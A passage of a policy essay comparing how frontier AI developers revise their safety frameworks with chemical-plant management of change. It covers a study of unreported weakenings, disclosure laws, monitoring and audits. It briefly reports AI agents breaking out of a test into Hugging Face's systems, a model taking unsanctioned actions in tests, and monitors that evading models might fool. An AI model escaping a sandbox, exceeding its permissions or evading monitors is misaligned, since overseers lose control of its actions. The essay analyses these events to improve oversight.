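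Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers than without it. This may be true, but no engineer can test it before a change, and every developer could make the same claim about itself.

A rival's conduct is best treated as evidence about how loosening a safeguard would affect safety. It can show that the safeguard now prevents less harm than it used to, which will sometimes be enough to justify weakening it. Wanting to keep up with a rival is more like Nypro's wish to resume production, which was not a technical basis for the bypass.

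If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly for that reason, its policy requires its report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to press for regulation. This is useful because a reader could at least see how much of the case depended on other companies' behaviour.

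### How much developers' own accounts leave out

Both of these loosenings were public, and their developers acknowledged them. Many others are harder to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* pointed out in December 2025 that outsiders can't tell adaptation from weakening without changelogs, which list what a developer changed between versions. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, cited this point and set out to measure how much changelogs leave out.

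Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, along with anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version. From these he chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment could be as firm as "must" or as loose as "may". He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger or strength, who was responsible for it, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

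For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Some accounts named the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change. His strict measure counts those changes as unidentified, while his lenient measure counts only changes that the account did not point to at all.

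xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. On the strict measure, 252 of them (64%) were unidentified, and on the lenient measure 118 (30%).

| Revision | Material changes | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
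| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Two changelog entries show the difference between a clear account and a vague one. Meta wrote that its response to a High risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which anyone can see is a loosening. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This meant that it now promised to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six.

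Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced that example with a comparison to "historical rates" while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, leaving only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. Its twelve-item changelog omits both this change and the footnote that exempts most derived models. The changelog includes the clause about rivals, which OpenAI introduced with the word "clarify".

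Zhu found that 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. On the strict measure, developers did not identify 70% of these weakenings in their accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of those count as strengthenings, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. A developer that replaces ten old promises with ten new ones may have become safer or less safe, and you can't tell which by counting promises. A weaker promise may also be a sensible correction.

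On the lenient measure, the figures for weakenings and strengthenings are nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to mention the general subject of a change in either case, but less likely to make clear what they had changed when it was a weakening. Zhu does not infer that they were hiding anything. Developers may describe additions more clearly simply because they are proudest of them.

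### How far to trust the figures

One person designed the study, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models did most of the other coding, and no second human checked it. Anthropic makes these models, and its policies are among the documents they coded. Zhu tested the coding by running it again and giving a sample to two other Claude models, but models from one family may make the same mistakes.

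The two other models' agreement with the final codes was weak on whether the developer had announced a change, partly announced it or not mentioned it. It was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Re-reading the disputed cases cut the lenient figure from 53% to 30%, but the strict one only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure therefore looks much steadier than the lenient one, which depends on how generously a reader interprets a vague sentence.

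Eight revisions by six companies are also too few to show which style of changelog works best, and the comparison between weakenings and strengthenings depends on only 54 strengthenings. The strict figure depends on the unit, and fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments. He has no comparable figure for other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at this. But he has published his data, and anyone who doubts an example can compare the two texts.

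### Redlines

A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1, which Anthropic had described as mostly clarifying. He found five material changes, of which four weakened a commitment and one added something. The redline marked all five, but on the strict measure Anthropic's two written summaries did not identify two of them.

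Readers can find such a change by comparing the texts. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report. By version 3.4, it promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The nearest changelog entry, under version 3.1, mentions a change in how the company uses internal feedback, but not that the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the people who wrote the report.

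Anthropic's (2026) online version history links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Anthropic says in its policy that it will record the differences between versions in the changelog. In the entry for version 3.0, it calls the version a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. Zhu could not find any mention in Anthropic's account of some changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

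A redline of a complete rewrite would admittedly be almost all red, and redlines give a corrected comma the same prominence as a deleted promise. For a rewrite, a table would work better, with each old commitment in one column and its replacement, or the word "removed", in the next. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Microsoft's entry might have read: "We will discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six. This is weaker."

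Outsiders also need the earlier versions of a framework to check what a developer says it changed. The changelog for Anthropic's second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, covers four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts them, so readers cannot check the changelog. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without changing its version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as spelling, but Meta had narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones.

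### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. If a large developer makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material modification", according to Zhu.

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least once a year. For each update, they must write a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and they must give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office could therefore compare the versions even when the public can't.

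New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks, as Anthropic notes. Zhu compares only the Californian and European rules on revisions, so his study does not show whether New York's law adds anything to them.

These duties apply to the framework, so an engineer who retunes a filter or a team that shortens a test owes no justification if the framework's wording stays the same. A vague reason may also be enough to comply. Zhu found no fall in unidentified changes after the Californian act took effect. The strict figure for such changes was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to establish the law's effect.

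The larger difference from management of change is timing. A plant must address the five matters before it makes the change. A developer in California could loosen its framework on 1 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. By then staff may already have released a model under the new rules, and the person writing the justification is defending a decision already made. Anthropic goes further and promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. But publishing on the first day still gives outsiders no chance to object in advance.

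Publishing the justification after the change can still help. People may think harder about their reasons if they know strangers will read them, and readers may spot a mistake in time to reverse it. Some reasons can't be published in advance, for instance those that describe a filter weakness attackers could use.

A developer could get some of the benefits of both by writing the full record before the change and publishing only its hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the code. An auditor who saw the record months later could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had rewritten the reasons in the meantime. Zhu already stores hashes of the frameworks, so that readers can tell whether a developer has replaced a file.

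### Reporting departures from a described safeguard

Most of these rules don't cover the retuned filter or the switched-off monitor, but Anthropic's risk reports can. Anthropic has promised to describe in each report any noteworthy cases since the last one in which its practice differed from its description of the safeguards, "including temporarily", and to explain what they meant for the overall level of risk. This promise first appeared in version 3.0 and was still in version 3.4.

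Suppose a team switches off a filter for a week and restores it on time. Under most frameworks, outsiders would never hear of it. Under Anthropic's policy, the company should mention the change in its next report if it considers it noteworthy. A useful entry would give the dates, the models affected, the safeguards that remained and anything that went wrong.

The word "noteworthy" leaves much to Anthropic's judgement. The policy is also more lenient about temporary changes, because Anthropic promises to try to keep the risk from rising significantly only for lasting ones. Yet the bypass at Flixborough lasted two months, and OpenAI's agents needed only three days to break into Hugging Face's systems. A temporary change can be more dangerous than a permanent one if people take less care over it.

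The company may also redact parts of the public report. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose each redaction and has aimed to explain it briefly. A reader may therefore know that something was removed but not whether it described a departure from a safeguard.

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it reported several ways it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed to show the margin of safety the old policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk.

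Few companies publish a list this candid. But in two cases, part of the remedy was to relax the rule. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, frequent deadlines had led teams to rush. It also dropped the fixed margin because its methods could not measure it reliably. The reason for the longer interval is plausible, and readers could weigh it because the changelog included both the old and new intervals. Still, when a company breaks a rule and then loosens it, the record should show why it did not improve its compliance instead.

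### OpenAI's rewrite

A good written record will matter more for OpenAI's next framework than for most others. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A search of news coverage up to early December found no finished version, though OpenAI could have released one without attracting attention.

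Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using the old version of its framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability, and linked to the company's page about the April 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

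OpenAI paused some training in August and announced stronger safeguards for Astra, so it may well have fulfilled the rule's purpose. But to check, an outsider needs to know which document now contains the Critical standard, when it took effect and who approved it. When the new framework appears, its list of changes should also show what happened to the rule on halting development, the clause about rivals and the footnote on derived models.

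## How well the procedure works, and whether it suits AI

A complete change record shows that a company followed its procedure, but not that the procedure made an accident less likely. In the decades since the US rule took effect in 1992, researchers have counted accidents, and inspectors and auditors have looked at what plants do. They have learned a good deal about how management of change fails, but very little about how often it succeeds.

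### What accident counts show

Researchers usually take a set of accident reports and count how many involve a failure of management of change. The results vary widely. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, searched the European Union's database of major accidents, which held 891 reports covering 1979 to August 2017. Only four explicitly concerned management of change, and in all four he found that the plant had not used the procedure. Laughland, a consultant who audits plants, found such a low number hard to believe. He tried many search terms, read more than 100 entries, and concluded that the information in the database was generally very poor.

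Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) had better material for *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, which draws on CSB investigations and companies' internal reports of 79 accidents at US chemical manufacturers. They checked each accident for 18 possible contributing factors and listed the five most common at each of three levels of severity. Design and preventive maintenance were on all three lists, while management of change was on none.

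Management of change could still fail often, since a factor ranked sixth on every list would also have scored nothing. The labels also overlap, because a badly designed modification can count as a design failure whether or not anyone reviewed it. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of ten chemical plant accidents worldwide that found management of change among the main factors.

Most accidents have several causes. The consultancy Primatech summarises an analysis of CSB investigations in which the average accident involved five issues, and some involved as many as 13. A better review of changes might have prevented such an accident, or it might have fixed one issue and left the other four. Many of the accidents the CSB investigates also fall outside OSHA's rule, which covered only 28 of the 68 completed investigations examined in *Process Safety Incidents* (Baybutt 2016). A count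 that includes the other 40 partly reflects accidents at plants that never had to follow the procedure.

### What inspectors and auditors found

Inspectors can find a missing review before it causes an accident. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA inspected refineries across the United States between 2007 and 2011. OSHA slides published by the CSB (2012) list 92 citations for management of change, or 9% of the citations issued under the rule. Equipment maintenance, safety information, operating procedures and full hazard studies each drew more citations. Of the 92, 39 were for failing to establish or implement a procedure at all, at least 15 years after the rule took effect.

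According to Primatech, OSHA found that employers may have an extensive written programme and still not carry it out properly, so it told inspectors of chemical plants to check what staff actually did. Companies' own checks can miss this failure. *Auditing MOC* (2018), a conference talk, warned that quality reviews of change files often confirm only that staff ticked certain boxes at the right time.

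Laughland's audits suggest why staff neglect the procedure. Several companies had no clear definition of a change, no reliable way to track unfinished actions and no guidance on when to hold a full hazard study. One refinery needed to add a time limit for temporary changes. Staff told the auditors that the system required too many signatures and that they "just want to get the job done". Paper forms got lost between offices. Some companies had apparently added signatures to make up for inexperienced staff, which slowed the procedure without fixing the inexperience. The companies were audited at their own request, or after an insurer raised concerns or an incident occurred, so they may not be typical.

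Companies seem able to improve. Laughland cites one that began counting the changes it had failed to complete properly and cut the number from 120 to zero by 2007. That is evidence of better administration, but a company could get the same result by closing forms faster without thinking more carefully about the changes.

### Why nobody knows the success rate

Researchers can't calculate the procedure's success rate from accident reports alone, because the reports leave out the harmful changes that reviewers refused or corrected. Suppose reviewers approved five changes that later caused explosions. If they stopped five other dangerous changes, the procedure caught half. If they stopped 995, it caught 99.5%. The accident reports would be identical in both cases.

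Accident files are also a selective sample of the failures. The US Government Accountability Office found that CSB received notice of 920 chemical accidents in 2007, 35 of them fatal, but investigated only one of the fatal ones (reported in CHEManager, 2014). The Board said it lacked the resources to do more. Hindsight can also distort the findings, a problem the National Academies describe as critical when investigators look only at the accident itself. Plants change constantly, so anyone who works backwards from an explosion will probably find some change that deserved a better review.

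Chemical companies could learn more by keeping the proposals that reviewers refused and asking independent engineers, who had not seen the verdict, whether each would have caused harm. The engineers' answers would still be opinions, because nobody can build a dangerous pipe to see whether it bursts. An AI developer can often run the equivalent test by building a weaker filter that reviewers rejected, running it on an isolated copy of the model and counting how many attacks get through. If it also tested a sample of approved changes, it could estimate how often its reviewers were right, at least about the harms it knows how to test.

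### Safeguards without a settled specification

A critic could object to the whole comparison because the procedure depends on records that AI developers may not have. OSHA requires a plant to keep detailed safety information, including its piping diagrams and the consequences of going outside its operating limits, and to document that its equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. Reviewers check each change against this information. If AI developers have nothing comparable, their reviewers will complete the same forms by guessing.

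This view has plenty of support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and points out that a model's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding systems. This makes it hard to say where the system under review ends. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), which compared AI developers' frameworks with international risk standards, found that the frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer may therefore know that a model scored below the threshold without knowing how much risk remains. International standards are not ready to fill this gap because they are abstract and the main standards body reviews its own only every five years.

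But plants often have poor files too. Safety information was the second most cited part of the rule in the refinery inspections. It drew 177 citations, 37 of them for missing or incorrect piping diagrams. OSHA allows a plant that has lost its original technical information to reconstruct it during a hazard study. A developer could likewise write a filter's specification the first time somebody proposes weakening the filter.

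This answers the critic for filters, monitors and access limits, because a developer can specify and measure their performance. The answer is weaker for a whole model. An engineer who has lost the specification for a pipe can test the steel and look up its strength, but a developer that tests a model's honesty in a thousand situations may still not know how it will behave in a new one. Where the safeguard is the model's own training, reviewers should trust the specification less and rely more on other safeguards that they can test separately.

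### The pace of change

An AI developer can edit a prompt several times in an afternoon, whereas a refinery may keep a pipe for decades. If a developer made 200 changes a week that touched a safeguard, and each took ten hours of expert time to review, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 50 people. Those reviewers would soon start approving changes without reading them.

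Most of those changes need no such review. If a five-minute automatic and human check clears 95% of them as replacements in kind, the checks take about 17 hours and the ten remaining reviews take 100 hours, together roughly three people's work. These figures are invented, and neither Laughland nor Wang and colleagues measured how long reviews take in plants. Laughland suggests a short form for simple changes and a long one for the rest, because using one form for everything encourages people to bypass the procedure.

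The saving depends on the five-minute check being right. If one of the 190 changes it clears each week is a loosening, about 50 loosenings a year will go without a full review. A developer should therefore fully review a small random sample of the changes the check clears, and tighten the check if any of them are loosenings.

Training raises a harder version of the problem, because it alters a model continuously and no one can approve each step. Plant processes also change from minute to minute, and nobody reviews every movement of a control valve, but OSHA requires written operating limits and written steps for correcting departures from them. A developer can likewise review the plan for a training run, including what the run will reward and which tools the model may use. The developer can also set limits on the model's behaviour and pause the run when tests show that the model has crossed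 them. This method fails if the tests don't measure what is going wrong, as when OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in GPT-4o.

### Hazards with no accident record

Refiners had known for a century about the corrosion that thinned the pipe at Richmond, but AI developers have no past accidents from which to estimate the frequency of the worst harms they worry about, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. Testing cannot easily replace a record of accidents. If a model does nothing dangerous in 300 test runs, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be about 1%, because such a model would pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would commit about 100 dangerous acts in 10,000 real runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million realistic runs with no dangerous behaviour.

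OSHA asks hazard study teams to evaluate qualitatively what could happen if safeguards failed, but doesn't require them to estimate a frequency. They must also consider any earlier incident that could have been catastrophic, even if it wasn't. By that standard, the AI incidents of July 2026 belong in future hazard reviews, although AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its own.

Still, plant engineers have an advantage beyond accident data, because they can calculate whether some equipment will fail. The missing calculation at Flixborough needed only the pressure and the dimensions of the pipe, so an engineer could have done it without having seen a bypass fail. AI researchers have no formula for calculating the chance of a disaster from a model and a filter setting. A reviewer who cannot calculate a probability should not base the decision on an invented one. For severe and irreversible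 harms, it makes more sense to ask whether the worst case is physically and practically possible, and which tested safeguard would still prevent it after the change.

### People and models that work against the safeguard

Attackers look for the gaps that nobody has measured, and corrosion in a pipe does not, so much of ordinary safety arithmetic is unreliable against them. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of getting at least one past it, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody blocks the account. Loosening the filter to 98% raises that chance to 87%. Someone who finds a wording that works can also share it, and the catch rate measured the week before is then a poor guide to how many harmful requests the filter will stop.

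Models can also work against safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test in July. The guide words used in a plant's hazard review don't cover equipment that finds its own way around a safeguard, such as a closed valve.

The remedy is to have skilled testers spend a fixed time trying to defeat the new setting before a filter is weakened. The change record can then state how long they needed, as well as the share of requests the filter stopped. An approver learns more about how well the filter resists a determined attacker from knowing that a specialist got through after six hours than from knowing that it stopped 98% of requests.

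The problem is harder when one model monitors another. In OpenAI's new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for attempts to defeat safeguards, among other things. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Two models with similar training may share a blind spot, so reviewers would need evidence that the monitor catches a model trying to evade it.

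### Changes that can be undone

Engineers can often reverse a software change in minutes, whereas Nypro would have had to shut down its plant to remove the bypass. An AI developer might reasonably ask why it should spend days reviewing a change it can undo so quickly.

How well the procedure works depends mainly on how long the team takes to notice the harm. Suppose a loosened safeguard lets through r more harmful requests a day at full release, and the change applies to a share f of the traffic. If the team takes D days to notice the harm and U days to reverse the change, r × f × (D + U) more harmful requests get through. If r is four, the change applies to all traffic, and the team takes three days to notice and ten minutes to reverse it, about twelve more get through. Making the reversal instant would barely change that. In July, AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the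 behaviour had begun three days earlier.

A developer can limit the damage by trying the new setting on 1% of its traffic, which cuts the expected number of additional harmful requests over three days from twelve to 0.12. But that is only one every 25 days, so a three-day trial without incident would provide almost no evidence about severe misuse. Small trials are good for finding common faults, such as a filter that blocks nurses. To find rare and serious ones, the team needs to test the setting with deliberate attacks before release.

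Some changes cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, so a review can prevent harm only if it happens before release.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Requiring the same paperwork for every change would also slow the changes that make a system safer, even when they are urgent. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly soon, but some other work stayed paused longer.

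A second tightening followed within days of new test results. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

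On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. If OpenAI had needed to complete a full hazard review before each of these steps, the models would have kept running in the meantime under safeguards it already considered inadequate.

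OpenAI reported that the tightening was very expensive and delayed its research, and a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work had priority for the move, which suggests that some of it had been delayed too. A long stop could therefore delay the safety research needed to end the stop.

Anthropic did not make a similar pause. It said its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be right, although Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, which ran without its hacking filters. Management of change would not have required Anthropic to justify continuing, because continuing is not a change. Only an approval that lapses when its assumptions fail would have required the company to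 do so.

### Reviewing loosenings first and tightenings afterwards

The US plant rule requires a review "prior to any change", even an improvement. This makes sense for equipment because a new safety device can block a pipe or overload a support. But operators don't have to wait for a committee in an emergency. OSHA requires plants to specify in advance when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to assign qualified operators to carry it out. The US nuclear rule also treats changes differently, as only those with a possible adverse effect go on to a full evaluation.

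AI developers could extend this to all their safeguards. They would need approval before loosening a safeguard, but one trained person could tighten one immediately and record the reason. A review would follow within perhaps five working days.

One way for the developer to tell a tightening from a loosening is to run the old and new versions on the same stored set of harmful requests. The change is a tightening only if the new version stops everything the old one stopped and no other safeguard becomes weaker. If a new filter stops more requests overall but misses some that the old one caught, the change is mixed and should wait for review like any other loosening. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, testers would have to repeat each request several times.

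Improving one safeguard can weaken the whole system. Suppose a monitor flags 100 runs a day, including eight of the ten harmful ones, and staff read every alert. Engineers then make it more sensitive, so it flags 500 runs, including nine of the ten. If staff can still read only 100 alerts, chosen at random, they will find about two harmful runs a day instead of eight. Under the stored test, this change would have counted as a tightening. The follow-up review should start with the people and systems that handle the result.

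Safeguards may also accumulate. A developer that makes ten emergency tightenings a month but can review only six will have 48 waiting after a year, and some will be blocking legitimate users unnecessarily. Automatic expiry would clear the backlog, but safeguards would then weaken just because nobody had time to review them. A reasonable compromise is to let tightenings for minor harms expire and keep those for severe harms until someone has reviewed them. The developer would have to employ enough reviewers, or some legitimate users would stay blocked for longer.

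People would also have a motive to misuse the fast route. A team in a hurry could bundle a weaker test with a stronger filter and call the package a tightening. Requiring staff to submit each safeguard change separately would make this harder but add paperwork.

### Who would check

Outside inspectors visit plants, but less often than the size of the rulebook might suggest. Before the refinery programme, accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73% of inspections, according to Laughland. A refinery inspection under the programme took about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. It found 11.2 violations on average and led to penalties of $76,821, less than 1% of the damage from the explosion at CONDEA Vista. A fine that small gives a company little financial reason to delay a profitable restart, so the inspection and the order to correct violations probably matter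 more than the fine.

OSHA extended the approach with *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017), which provides for planned and unplanned inspections in all OSHA regions. Wang and colleagues found that inspections of chemical manufacturers fell by about 20% between 2010 and 2014 and then stayed roughly level, while citations fell by more than 40% over the decade. They suggest that funding and the way OSHA selects inspections may explain part of the fall, so the figures don't clearly show that plants became safer.

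The CSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not issue fines. It still publishes reports, including some on accidents in 2025. One volume, described in Chemical Processing's *CSB issues new incident reports, final findings on Pemex, Dow chemical releases*, covers 13 serious incidents that killed two people and caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A federal rule required companies to submit the information, so researchers get a less selective record than full investigations provide. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the newer reports to study 81 incidents.

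Outside scrutiny of AI developers depends much more on what the companies choose to offer. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily" of its plan to delay Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked its outside reviewers to examine a single week. An accident board would choose which dates to examine and could ask why staff had let the tests continue after the earlier warnings. Serious AI incidents are still few enough that a small board could investigate most of them, which CSB has never been able to do for chemical accidents.

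Audits could catch changes that never become incidents, but only if auditors start from what actually changed. Laughland's advice to a British power station was to walk around the plant and compare its work orders with its change records. Neither the Californian and European rules on published frameworks nor Anthropic's yearly outside review would necessarily reveal that an engineer had weakened a filter without a review.

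An AI developer's software can make that comparison much easier, because it can log every new version of a filter, prompt or monitor as it goes live. Suppose 2% of those changes skipped a required review. An auditor who picked 50 changes at random from the log would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that skipped review, and picking 150 would raise the chance to 95%. An auditor who checked only completed review forms would find none. A law or agreement that requires audits would therefore need to give auditors access to the log and forbid the company from choosing the sample.
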